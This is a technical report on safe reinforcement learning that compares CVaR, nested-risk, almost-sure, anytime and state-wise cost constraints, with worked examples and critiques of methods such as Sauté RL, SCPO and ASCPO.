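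To find the best policy, the method adds the current tail fraction to the state and picks the best action separately for each fraction. One calculation would then give the best policy for every ε. Other researchers adopted the method, including to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that this optimisation step can give the wrong answer, no matter how finely the designer divides the tail fractions. The table shows the formula's weighted sum for the delivery robot at ε = 0.5, for three possible shares of blocked-route episodes in the worst half.

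| Share from the blocked route | Always detour | Always shortcut | Better action in each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

A policy has to commit to one action at the blockage, so its CVaR is the highest value in that action's column. This is 100 for the detour and 114 for the shortcut, so the lowest possible CVaR is 100. The method instead picks the better action in each row, as if the robot could choose after seeing the opponent's share. The highest value in the resulting column is 96, which no policy can achieve, so the method would wrongly report that a budget of 98 can be met.

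Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that any such error makes a policy look safer than it is. They also give an example with three actions where the method picks the wrong one at ε = 0.5. The method assumes a tail fraction of 0.5 in the deciding state, but all the episodes that pass through this state belong to the worst half, so the true fraction is 1.

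In the same case, starting with ε at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 always leads to a tail fraction of 0.5 in that state, but the best action differs for each starting value. Therefore, no single policy based on the state and tail fraction can be optimal for every ε. Godbout and Durand recommend training a policy for one chosen ε, though they still see practical value in the approach because the tail fraction is bounded.

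Hau and colleagues thank Chow for comments that inspired their paper. They also explain which results still hold:

- The formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the tracked tail fraction.
- A similar decomposition works for optimising VaR, and so for chance constraints. In that formula, the shares are chosen to make the VaR as low as possible. The agent chooses its actions for the same purpose, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter.
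- Methods that track accumulated cost, such as Bäuerle and Ott's, are unaffected.

### Nesting one-step risks

Nesting risk measures changes the objective so that dynamic programming works. According to *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a sequence of risk measures over time is equivalent to nested one-step measures if it meets certain conditions, including versions of the coherence axioms. In Ruszczyński's Markov risk measures (2010), each one-step measure depends only on the current state and action.

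Using CVaR at every step gives iterated CVaR, which Hardy and Wirch defined in 2004. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study how an agent can learn under this objective when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Written for costs, the lowest achievable risk from state s at step h is

V(s, h) = min over a of { c(s, a) + CVaR(V(s′, h + 1); ε) },

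where the CVaR is over the random next state s′, and V is 0 after the last step. The designer can solve this by backward induction, and the best action depends only on the state and the step. For endless discounted episodes, Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, note that one deterministic policy is optimal from every state at once. They also point out that iterated CVaR is a form of distributionally robust reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy that does best under the worst transition probabilities in a given range.

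As ε approaches zero, the CVaR in this formula becomes the maximum over all possible next states. Du and colleagues call this limiting case Worst Path RL. Nested and static risk are then equal, because both are the highest possible total cost. Iterated CVaR already reaches this value when ε is no larger than the smallest non-zero transition probability. This is why the nested CVaR of the robot with two brakes was 100, the cost of a crash.

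### Reading a nested number

A static CVaR of 25 at ε = 0.1 means that the worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of 25. Nested CVaR has no such interpretation.

The nested CVaR depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the designer models the failure of both brakes as a single step with probability 0.01, the nested CVaR falls from 100 to 10, although the robot is the same.

Nested CVaR can describe episodes that practically never happen. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of incurring one unit of cost at each of 1,000 steps, independently. The average total cost is 100, and the static CVaR at ε = 0.1 is about 117. The nested CVaR is 1,000, because it counts only the worst tenth of outcomes at every step, and that tenth always incurs the cost. The probability of actually reaching that total is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

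Nested CVaR can also be lower than static CVaR. At ε = 0.7, the nested calculation selects the shortcut for the delivery robot, a policy with a nested CVaR of 88.8 and a static CVaR of 107.1. A nested limit of 90 would therefore allow this policy, even though its worst 70% of episodes have an average cost of 107.1. A nested CVaR limit does guarantee that expected cost is within the budget, because the CVaR at each step is at least as high as the mean.

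### Which one suits which requirement

Du and colleagues recommend static CVaR where bad outcomes mean higher costs but not fatal damage, as in finance, and iterated CVaR for safety-critical uses, such as clinical treatment and unmanned helicopters. They argue that a static limit can let the agent enter catastrophic states as long as the total risk stays acceptable, while iterated CVaR controls the risk at each stage. Mortensen and Talebi are more neutral, noting that the added caution of iterated CVaR can be either desirable or excessive.

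The helicopter example does not fully support the recommendation. Suppose a control failure occurs with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps, and any failure causes a crash that costs 1,000 and ends the flight. The probability of a crash is 9.5%, so the static CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 952. The nested CVaR is 634, because the opponent can raise the failure probability to at most 1% at each step. Nested CVaR is stricter when a disaster takes several unlikely events in a row or when small harms add up over many steps, but it can be more lenient when a single event is enough. Du and colleagues want a policy that keeps the helicopter from crashing even if a failure occurs, which requires either an ε no larger than the failure probability or the worst-path objective.

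Static CVaR is the better choice when the requirement concerns totals, such as a mission's radiation dose or the loss on an investment. It is also easier to test, because a tester can run 1,000 episodes and average the cost of the worst 100. Nested CVaR can't be estimated from recorded totals alone, because it also depends on the probabilities at each step.

Nested CVaR is the better choice when people will reassess the plan partway through. A doctor halfway through a treatment needs a plan that is still acceptable for the patient's current condition, and a plan chosen using static CVaR may not be. Nested CVaR also depends less on the assumption that safeguards fail independently. If the same fault tends to damage both brakes, so that the backup fails half the time after the main brake has failed, the robot's static CVaR rises from 10 to 50, while its nested CVaR stays at 100.

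## How can a policy stay within budget in every episode?

Limits on failure probability, CVaR and nested risk can all accept a policy that sometimes exceeds the budget. An almost-sure constraint accepts no such policy:

P(C ≤ d) = 1.

An anytime constraint applies the same requirement to the running total after every step:

P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ d for every step k) = 1.

If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so a limit on the final total is equivalent to an anytime limit, which applies to the running total at every step. The two differ when an agent can win back part of its budget. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car, where burned fuel is the cost, the tank's capacity is the budget and refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres, and the car burns 30, burns another 30 and then takes on 40. The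 final total is 20, which is within budget, but the running total reaches 60, so the car runs out of fuel before it can refuel. This plan satisfies a limit on the final total but violates an anytime limit.

McMahan and Zhu's method also allows separate lower and upper limits at each step. For example, a lower limit of 0 on fuel used rules out plans that fill the tank beyond its capacity.

### One offer, four policies

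An example adapted from McMahan and Zhu shows why other limits don't give this guarantee. The budget is 25 and an episode has two steps. The first step costs 25 or nothing, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can accept an offer that earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 25, or decline it at no cost.

| Limit | Best policy | Expected reward | Episodes over budget |
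|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime, agent remembers its cost | Accept only if the first step cost nothing | 5 | 0% |
| Anytime, no memory | Always decline | 0 | 0% |
| Expected cost, no memory | Accept with probability 0.5 | 5 | 25% |
| 10% chance constraint, agent remembers its cost | Accept if the first step cost nothing, otherwise with probability 0.2 | 6 | 10% |

An agent without memory can't tell whether it has 25 left in its budget or nothing, so it can only be safe by always declining the offer. It would earn nothing even if the offer were worth 10 million, which is why McMahan and Zhu describe such policies as arbitrarily suboptimal. A stricter limit on expected cost doesn't help either. To keep the agent within 25 in every episode, the designer has to lower the expected-cost budget to 12.5, and then the agent never accepts the offer.

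*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares a limit on damage in every episode with a limit on average damage, using a task much like Mhamed and Gu's. The agent can repeat an action that earns 1 and causes one unit of damage each time. With a budget of 5 for every episode, it can take the action five times before it must stop. With a limit of 5 on average damage, the best memoryless policy takes the action with probability 5/6 each time. It earns 5 on average, the same as the policy that stops after five, but it exceeds 5 units of damage in (5/6)⁶ ≈ 33% of episodes.

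### Sauté RL: the remaining budget as part of the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn the almost-sure constraint into an ordinary learning problem by changing the environment in three ways:

- The agent observes its remaining budget z along with the usual state. At the start, z = d.
- After each step with cost c, z becomes (z − c)/γ, where γ is the discount factor for cost. Dividing by γ has the same effect as shrinking later costs. The experiments use γ = 1, so z simply falls by c.
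- The learner receives the normal reward while z is at least 0. Once z is negative, it receives a penalty of −n at every step instead.

Suppose the budget is 5, every step earns a reward of 1, and n is 200.

| Step | Remaining budget before the step | Cost | Reward for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | −200 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | −200 |

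The episode's total is −396. If the agent had chosen an action with a cost of at most 2 at step 4 and incurred no further costs, the total would have been 6. Because z is part of the state, a critic can learn that the costly action is dangerous with 2 units left and harmless with 5. In an episode with a fixed end, the learner must also check z after the last step, or an overrun on that step would bring no penalty.

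The learning algorithm doesn't change, so Sootla and colleagues could combine the method with PPO, TRPO (the trust-region method that CPO extends) and several others. One policy can also work for several budgets, because the budget only sets the starting value of z. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60.

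### What a finite penalty guarantees

With an infinite penalty for overruns, any policy that might exceed the budget would have an expected reward of minus infinity. If some policy has a finite expected reward, the best one therefore also solves the almost-sure problem. But a learner can't train on infinite values, so the penalty must be a finite number n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches the infinite-penalty value as n grows, and they acknowledge that any finite n solves the problem only approximately.

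Suppose a safe plan earns 1. A risky plan earns 2, but with probability p it overruns the budget and the episode's total is −200 instead. The risky plan's expected total is 2 − 202p, which is higher than 1 whenever p is below about 0.5%, so the best policy under the penalty can overrun the budget.

More generally, let R be the most an agent can earn in an episode, V the expected reward of some safe policy, and N the smallest total penalty for an overrun. A policy that overruns with probability p scores at most R − pN, and the best policy scores at least V, so its overrun probability is at most (R − V)/N. A finite penalty thus works like a chance constraint whose level the designer doesn't set directly. N is small if overruns can happen late in an episode, because few steps remain for the agent to receive the penalty.

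Raising n tightens this bound but can make training worse. In a test on a simulated double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with extreme costs, but n = 10,000 and n = 100,000 produced more of them. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs in the test lie between 0 and 1.

On a simpler pendulum task, their policies stayed within budget in every test episode, and the paper describes them as safe with probability one. The evaluation used 5 training runs and 100 test episodes. Even if each run had 100 separate test episodes, a policy that overruns in 0.6% of episodes would have about a 5% chance of staying within budget in all 500. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, the predecessors of Safety-Gymnasium, a few episodes exceeded the budget, though far fewer than under CPO or a Lagrange multiplier on expected cost.

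The paper also reports that a CVaR limit left a significant number of high-cost episodes. That comparison is hard to interpret because the paper sets α = 0.01, which in its own formula means averaging over the worst 99% of episodes, almost the same as the mean. The paper describes this limit as an approximation of the almost-sure one, which suggests that the intended tail was 1%.

### Simmer: raising the budget during training

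Sauté RL doesn't prevent budget overruns during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) proposes a partial remedy called Simmer, which starts with a strict budget and raises it to the intended one. The researchers had observed that lower budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training.

Simmer has two versions. One uses a controller that compares the measured cost with a planned schedule and adjusts the budget in proportion to the current gap and the sum of recent gaps. The other learns when to move between a few fixed budget levels. It gets a reward of 2 for lowering the budget when the policy is unsafe or raising it when the policy is well within the limit.

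On the pendulum task, both versions reduced the number of training episodes that broke the limit. The controller did better, but it needs more prior knowledge because the designer must choose the schedule. A burst of violations remained at the start of training, which the researchers consider unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment. They give no provable safety guarantee, and the method needs more data because it effectively learns a series of policies.

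The paper also argues that including the remaining budget in the state helps under a limit on expected cost. Suppose two routes through a hazard cross in the middle. One costs 4 before the crossing and 1 after, and the other costs 1 before and 4 after. Both fit a budget of 5, but a robot that switches from the first to the second at the crossing incurs a total cost of 8. In the experiments, adding the remaining budget to the state made training more stable even when the limit applied only to average cost.

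### Building the safe states forwards

McMahan and Zhu remove unsafe actions instead of penalising them. They first prove that the agent doesn't need a random policy. If a policy satisfies an anytime limit, every action it might take must be safe, because the limit covers every possible episode. The designer can therefore replace each random choice with the action in it that has the highest expected reward, without raising the worst possible cost or lowering the expected reward. But under expected-cost and CVaR limits, a random policy can get more reward than any deterministic one.

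McMahan and Zhu build a table of pairs, each made up of a state and the total cost so far. A table with every conceivable total would be infinite, so they start with the initial state and a total of 0 and work forwards. For each pair, they keep only the actions that cannot push the total over the budget, and add every pair that these actions can lead to. Ordinary backward induction on the resulting table then finds the best policy.

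Suppose a vehicle makes three moves with 4 units of fuel. A slow move uses 1 unit and earns 1. A fast move earns 3 and uses 1 or 2 units with equal probability. The table shows the best move and the expected reward from that point on.

| Fuel used so far | Before move 1 | Before move 2 | Before move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast, 6.5 | – | – |
| 1 | – | Fast, 5 | – |
| 2 | – | Slow, 2 | Fast, 3 |
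| 3 | – | – | Slow, 1 |
| 4 | – | – | No safe move |

The forward step checks only the next cost, so it includes the dead end in the last row. Backward induction gives that entry a value of minus infinity, so the vehicle moves slowly after using 2 units on its first move. If every state has an action that costs nothing, there are no dead ends, and the table contains exactly the pairs that safe policies can reach.

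The best reward under an anytime limit can change abruptly. If the only rewarding action has a cost of exactly 25, lowering the budget from 25 to 24.99 reduces the best reward to zero. Under a limit on expected cost, the agent could still take the action in 99.96% of episodes. Finding an exact solution is NP-hard in general, partly because the number of possible cost totals can grow exponentially with episode length.

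### The least budget that works

An almost-sure limit may be impossible to meet, and a designer would like to know this before training starts. Castellano and colleagues compute the smallest budget that makes each action safe, for problems where each step causes either no damage or one unit. If k(s, a) is the least budget needed to take action a in state s, then

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of { damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) },

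where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if damage can occur on that transition and 0 otherwise. The algorithm sets every k to 0 and applies this formula until nothing changes. The starting point matters because adding 1 to every correct value gives another solution of the same equation.

Suppose a robot can take a short route through two doorways or a long route through one, and might scrape itself once in each doorway. To stay within budget in every episode, it needs a budget of at least 2 scrapes for the short route and 1 for the long one, however rare scrapes are. The robot must therefore take the long route if the budget is 1, and no policy meets a budget of 0.

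A policy that tracks its remaining budget is safe exactly when it never takes an action whose least budget is higher than what remains. This test also rules out actions that could leave too little budget for later moves. If the formula uses the vehicle's actual fuel use instead of single units of damage, the least budgets are 3 before the first move, 2 before the second and 1 before the third. A vehicle with 2 units left before its second move can't move fast, because it might then have nothing left for its third.

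Because the least budgets don't depend on reward, a learner can find them before it looks for a good policy. An earlier paper, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), showed that a learner can find a similar safety barrier separately from the reward in finite expected time. McMahan and Zhu point out that knowing the least budgets doesn't make the best policy easy to compute, since the problem is NP-hard even with a budget of 1.

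### Events that are missing from the data

These methods assume that the designer knows which events are possible. The exact probabilities don't matter, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ restricts the policy as much as one with probability 0.5. A learner that estimates transitions from data therefore only needs every possible event to appear in the data at least once.

Castellano and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the learner samples each pair of state and action at least

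(1/μ) · ln(2S²A/δ)

times. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and μ is a lower bound on the probability of any event that can occur. With 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,430 samples per pair if μ is 1%, and about 14.3 million if μ is one in a million.

The designer has to supply μ, because data alone can't show that an event is impossible. An event with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. Every observed transition is possible, so an incomplete sample can make the estimate of the least budget too low but never too high. If no possible event is rarer than μ, then with 95% probability over the data, the policy stays within budget in every episode.

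Lu and Yi allow unseen outcomes some small probability, which uses up part of ε. An almost-sure limit has no ε, so if the designer treats every unseen transition as possible, each action might lead to the worst state, and often no policy meets the limit.

Noise raises a similar problem. Sootla and colleagues give Gaussian transitions as an example that satisfies their technical assumptions. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a robot near a hazard always has some tiny probability of entering it. If entering it would exceed the budget, no policy satisfies the almost-sure constraint, and a finite penalty can only make overruns rare.

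### Recent uses of the remaining budget

In 2026, several papers used a similar extra state for weaker limits. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies tasks that never end and have a limit on long-run average cost. The extra state tracks how far the agent has gone over the limit in total. A penalty function Φ is zero while the agent is not over, then rises quadratically at first and linearly beyond a certain point. At each step, the learner's reward changes by the difference between the old and new values of Φ.

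An agent that exceeds the budget and later gets back within it therefore recovers the whole penalty. In Sauté RL, with costs that are never negative, the penalty continues to the end of the episode. Because Φ never rises steeply, the reward at each step stays bounded. Yu and colleagues use this to prove that, with high probability, the total violation over T steps grows roughly as √T, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. This guarantee suits a limit on the long-run average, but it allows temporary overruns that an anytime limit forbids.

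*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to offline learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data. It identifies pairs of state and remaining budget from which the agent can stay within budget, each with at least one safe action. These pairs play a similar role to Castellano and colleagues' least budgets, but the paper uses them to enforce the cost limit of a constrained MDP.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the cost of each next action while the agent is running, based on the remaining budget, the number of steps left and the context. With 10 units and 20 steps left, for example, an equal split would allow 0.5 for the next step. Every episode stays within budget if the limit never exceeds the remaining budget, the agent can predict each action's cost exactly, and some allowed action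 always exists.

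## How are limits enforced at every state and time step?

If a robot has a budget of ten contacts with a person per episode, a crushing grip counts the same as a light brush. To prevent this kind of harm, the limit should apply at every time step. The robot may then touch the person as often as the task requires, but it may never press harder than, say, 40 newtons.

A state-wise constraint has this form. If cₜ is the cost of step t and d is the limit, it requires

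cₜ ≤ d at every step t of every episode.

An every-step limit applies to each step's cost separately, so a single contact at 41 newtons breaks it even though a thousand contacts at 30 newtons do not. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only above a stable surface. Letting go anywhere else breaks the limit, even if the robot has kept to it at every earlier step.

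In principle, an ordinary CMDP can express this limit by assigning a cost of 1 to every step above d and setting the budget to 0. The average number of violations is zero only if violations have probability zero. But a zero budget makes training awkward. The average can never fall below zero, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never come down. Many convergence proofs also require a policy whose average cost is strictly below the budget, and no such policy exists here.

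### Too close to brake

Checking each action against the limit just before the agent takes it isn't enough. The braking car from earlier needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from a wall, no action will make it hit anything in the next tenth of a second. But even with full braking from this moment, it reaches the wall at 10 metres per second.

The agent therefore has to stay within the feasible set, which contains the states from which some policy can keep the limit at every later step. For the car, these are the states with at least v²/10 metres of room. If a designer knows which transitions are possible and the number of states is finite, a simple procedure finds the set:

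1. Start with all the states that satisfy the limit.
2. Delete every state in which each available action either breaks the limit or might lead to a deleted state.
3. Repeat until there is nothing more to delete.

A policy never breaks the limit if it starts in the remaining set and takes only actions that are certain to keep it there. For limits on yes-or-no damage, the remaining set contains exactly the states where Castellano and colleagues' least budget is zero.

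### A critic for the worst moment

Most robots have too many states for this procedure, so researchers train a critic instead. An ordinary cost critic learns the total cost still to come, which isn't much use here, since a total of 120 could mean twelve contacts at 10 newtons or one at 120. A reachability critic learns the highest cost still to come. The name comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory that computes this worst future cost for a known system. The two critics differ only in the value they learn to predict at each step:

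- cost critic: c + Q(next state)
- reachability critic: max{ c, Q(next state) }

For the car, let the cost be the speed at which it hits the wall. At 30 metres from the wall the current cost is 0, but a reachability critic for the best braking policy gives a value of 10. The feasible set contains every state from which some policy can achieve a value of at most d.

However, a critic that averages over next states before taking the maximum can underestimate the expected maximum. Suppose a robot presses with 20 newtons now and will press with either 0 or 40 at the next step, with equal probability. The critic's value for the next state is the average, 20, so its value for the current state is max{20, 20} = 20. But the highest force over the two steps is 20 in half of the episodes and 40 in the other half, an average of 30. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Absolute State-wise Constrained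 Policy Optimization* that the maximum also makes the critic's error hard to bound, and that they know of no reachability-based reinforcement learning method with such a bound.

### Turning a maximum into a sum

State-wise constrained policy optimization, an earlier method from the same group, avoids the problem with a change of bookkeeping. (Its abbreviation, SCPO, is also the title of Mhamed and Gu's unrelated paper.) The agent keeps track of M, the highest cost so far in the episode, and each step is charged only for the amount by which it raises M:

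Dₜ = max{ cₜ − Mₜ, 0 }.

The first step is charged its full cost. The charges then add up to the highest cost of the episode, as in this example with five contacts:

| Step | Force | Highest force before the step | Charge | Total force still to come | Highest force still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 10 | 120 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 110 | 45 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 80 | 45 |
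| 4 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| 5 | 15 | 45 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The maximum force rises by 10, 20, 0, 15 and 0 over the five steps, and these increases add up to the final maximum of 45. Because the maximum is a sum over steps, an ordinary cost critic can learn its expected value, and a trust-region method like CPO can keep that value below d. The state has to include M, the largest force so far, because a force of 20 raises the maximum if the robot's largest force was 10 but not if it was 30.

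This also saves computation, because SCPO has only one constraint per type of cost. A separate limit on every step would require one constraint per step, and the computation needed to solve the problem would grow almost with the cube of the episode length. However, the charges add up to the maximum only if they are undiscounted, so the bound on how far an update can exceed the limit grows with the length of the episode.

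The critic is harder to train than usual because most charges are zero and the total remaining charge cannot rise during an episode. ASCPO, the 2024 successor of SCPO, adds a training penalty whenever the critic's predictions rise within an episode. This reduced costs faster in tests on four tasks.

Another weakness of this definition is that after one contact at 45 newtons, which already breaks the limit, further contacts at up to 45 newtons add no charge. The learner therefore has no reason to limit the damage in the rest of that episode.

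### From the average maximum to a probable one

SCPO limits the expected maximum cost in an episode, so it has the problem described at the start of this report. If a robot's highest force is 20 newtons in nine episodes out of ten and 100 newtons in the tenth, the expected maximum is 28 newtons. The robot meets a limit of 40 newtons on the expected maximum but exceeds 40 newtons in a tenth of its episodes.

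ASCPO therefore uses the variance as well. Let E and V be the mean and variance of the highest cost in an episode, and let k be a number that the designer chooses. ASCPO requires

E + kV ≤ d.

The guarantee comes from the one-sided inequality that Tangri and Calliess use for total costs (Cantelli's). With a margin of t = kV above the mean, it gives

P(highest cost > E + kV) ≤ 1/(k²V + 1).

If a policy meets the constraint, its highest cost therefore stays within d with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²V + 1). To get one bound for all policies, the theorem replaces V with the smallest variance any policy can have, which it assumes is greater than zero.

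Using V instead of the standard deviation makes the result of the test depend on the unit of measurement, because a variance has different units from a mean. The robot above has a mean of 28 newtons and a variance of 576. With k = 7, the value in ASCPO's experiments, the margin is 4,032 newtons and the robot fails the test by a long way. If the designer records the same forces in kilonewtons, the variance is 0.000576 and the margin is only about 4 newtons. The robot now passes a limit of 40 newtons, although it still exceeds that limit in one episode out of ten. The theorem still holds, but with these numbers it guarantees only that at most 97% of episodes exceed the limit, which is too weak to be useful. Tangri and Calliess's margin of 7 standard deviations would be 168 newtons in either unit.

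To update a policy, ASCPO needs to bound E and V for the new policy using only episodes from the old one. It splits the variance into the variation between episodes with the same start and the variation between the averages of different starts, and bounds each part. For example, if half the starts always lead to a maximum of 0 and the other half to 20, the first part is 0 and the second is 100.

The exact bounds are hard to compute and would allow only tiny updates, so the practical algorithm uses a trust region, replaces some maxima over all states with averages, and has the designer tune two terms of the bound by hand. If no policy in the trust region meets the constraint, the algorithm ignores reward and reduces the violation. The theorem doesn't cover this simplified version.

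### What the 2024 benchmark showed

The ASCPO paper (October 2024) compares 12 algorithms on 19 tasks from GUARD, a benchmark of simulated robots that must reach a goal. The robots include a point mass, a three-link swimmer, a drone and several walking machines. In most tasks, the cost is how deep the robot is inside a hazard, and touching a pillar adds a cost of 1 per step. Each run lasted 6 million steps, and results are averaged over only two random seeds. The table gives the average total cost per episode at the end of training for six of the tasks.

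| Task | TRPO, no limit | CPO | SCPO | ASCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.622 | 0.196 | 0.092 | 0.041 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 2.358 | 0.845 | 3.256 | 0.434 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.000 |
| Swimmer, 8 hazards | 0.775 | 0.811 | 1.009 | 0.763 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.231 | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.013 |
| Walker, 8 hazards | 0.422 | 0.322 | 0.276 | 0.194 |

ASCPO had the lowest cost, or tied for it, in 16 of the 19 tasks. Its reward was never more than about 3% below that of TRPO, and it used less than 1% more memory and time than the other methods. But its cost was below 0.05 in only 11 tasks, and in the hardest swimmer task it hardly improved on having no limit. Two methods that limit CVaR did little better than TRPO in many of the tasks. The published figures for the robot arm and the humanoid are identical for most of the algorithms, which looks like a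 copying error.

These results show how well the algorithms train, but not which limit is better, because every method with a limit had to keep its cost at 0. Since costs are never negative, an expected total of 0, an expected maximum of 0 and a maximum of 0 in every episode are all the same requirement. The same reasoning applies to ASCPO's own constraint, since E + kV can be at most 0 only if a policy never incurs any cost. Wherever the measured cost is above 0, the final policy therefore doesn't meet the constraint, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

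The table also measures total cost, while SCPO and ASCPO limit the maximum cost at any step. In the pillar tasks, the first touch raises that maximum to 1 and later touches don't raise it further. This may be why SCPO did worse than training with no limit when there were 8 pillars, although it did better with 1 and 4. The paper's overall score, which puts ASCPO far ahead, divides TRPO's cost by each method's cost, so a single task where a method's cost is close to zero can dominate its average.

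### Safe during training, or only afterwards?

A state-wise limit may have to hold from the start of training or only once the policy is finished. A robot can be allowed to crash while it learns in a simulator, but not while it learns in a hospital.

Methods that aim for safety after training usually need no model of the environment. Some penalize violations, and others add a safety critic that checks each proposed action. In conservative safety critics, for example, the agent samples actions from its policy until the critic predicts a risk below the limit. The critic is trained to overestimate that risk. Both kinds of method learn from the agent's experience, so the agent has to make mistakes first. Zhao and colleagues list no guarantee for either.

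A safety layer replaces a proposed action with the closest one whose predicted cost is within the limit. To predict the cost, it assumes that cost changes linearly with the action. Suppose a motor command of 5 would make a robot press with 48 newtons, the limit is 40, and near this command the force falls by 19.2 newtons for each unit the command is lowered. The layer lowers the command by 8/19.2, to 4.58. If the force actually grows with the square of the command, the robot then presses with 40.3 newtons, slightly over the limit. The error can be much larger for robots with more complicated dynamics. In the GUARD experiments, a safety layer reduced the drone's cost with 8 hazards from 0.231 to 0.023, but raised the cost of a four-legged robot from 0.40 to 11.5. The first third of training also ran without any limit, to collect data for the layer's critic.

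A control barrier function corrects actions using a known model. The designer chooses a function h that is positive when the agent is safely inside the feasible set and zero at its edge, and allows only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(current state),

where κ is a fraction such as 0.2. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus v²/10. At 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the wall, h is 10, so it may fall to 8 in the next step. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car can keep its speed for one step, which takes it 2 metres closer. After that h may fall by only 1.6, so the car must begin to brake, gently at first. It approaches the edge of the feasible set ever more slowly and never crosses it. If the designer had used the distance to the wall alone, the car would have been allowed to come too close to stop.

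Methods that promise safety during training all need this kind of prior knowledge in some form. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists what each one assumes, including:

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Safety layer | The cost of the next step is linear in the action |
| Reachable sets computed in advance | The full equations of motion |
| ShieldNN | A vehicle that follows a simple steering model |
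| Implicit safe set algorithm | A simulator that accurately predicts the result of any action |
| Learning with stability guarantees | A safe starting policy, and a bound on how sharply the dynamics can change |

The last method starts with a small set of behaviour known to be safe and extends it only when the data confirm that the extension is safe. It needs less knowledge than a barrier function but explores more cautiously.

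The boundary between the two groups isn't sharp. One method combines a barrier function with a learned correction for whatever the model leaves out. Zhao and colleagues class it as safe after training, while Wachi and colleagues class it as safe during training as well. The method's guarantee holds only if the uncertainty estimates for the learned correction are accurate.

### Which limits convert into which

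Wachi and colleagues compare seven kinds of limit and prove which ones a designer can convert into another. A conversion is exact if the same policies satisfy both limits.

| Limit | Converts into | Type of conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of unsafe visits | Expected total cost | Exact: an unsafe visit costs 1 |
| Expected total cost | Expected cost of each step | Exact: each step's limit is the expected remaining budget |
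| Total cost in every episode | Cost of each step in every episode | Exact: each step's limit is the remaining budget |
| Cost of each step, same limit throughout | Cost of each step, limit can vary | Exact: a special case |
| Probability of any unsafe visit | Expected number of unsafe visits | One way: the new limit is stricter |

The third row is the main link between budgets and state-wise limits. If costs are never negative, the total cost stays within budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. In the Sauté RL example, the fourth step breaks its limit because it costs 3 when only 2 units are left.

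Wachi and colleagues conclude that variable step limits are the more general form. However, the limit for each step depends on what the agent has already done, so no fixed list of limits can replace a budget. Suppose the budget is 10 over two steps. One policy spends 10 at the first step and nothing at the second, and another does the reverse. A fixed list that allows both policies must allow 10 at each step, so it also allows a policy that spends 20. The remaining budget therefore has to be part of the state, as in Sauté RL. For expected cost, the step limits also depend on the policy that the designer is trying to find, so converting a budget into step limits is useful in proofs but doesn't provide numbers to train with.

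The survey doesn't show how to convert step limits back into limits on totals, but the zero budget on violations at the start of this section does this if the cost may be redefined. The conversion in the last row can't be reversed this way, because a policy may meet the limit on the probability of an unsafe visit but fail the stricter limit, like the robot that rarely gets stuck but then stays stuck for 200 steps.

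Wachi and colleagues expect methods that enforce limits at every step to become more important, because these limits are easier to handle than limits on totals in both theory and practice. For now, most algorithms in widely used software libraries limit totals.

### Checking a policy after training

If training can't guarantee a state-wise limit, a designer can test the finished policy at each state. He et al. (2026) do this for VIA, their navigation policy trained with a CVaR limit, to learn what the robot might do if its sensors are slightly wrong.

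For each state, He et al. let every input to the policy's neural network vary by up to 0.01. A tool called POLAR follows this range of inputs through the network, approximating the possible values at each layer by a polynomial and adding an interval that covers the approximation error. This gives a guaranteed range for the robot's forward speed and another for its turning speed. They take the lowest, middle and highest value of each range, simulate all nine combinations for one control step, and count the state as safe if the robot never comes within 0.4 metres of an obstacle. The safety rate is the share of states counted as safe.

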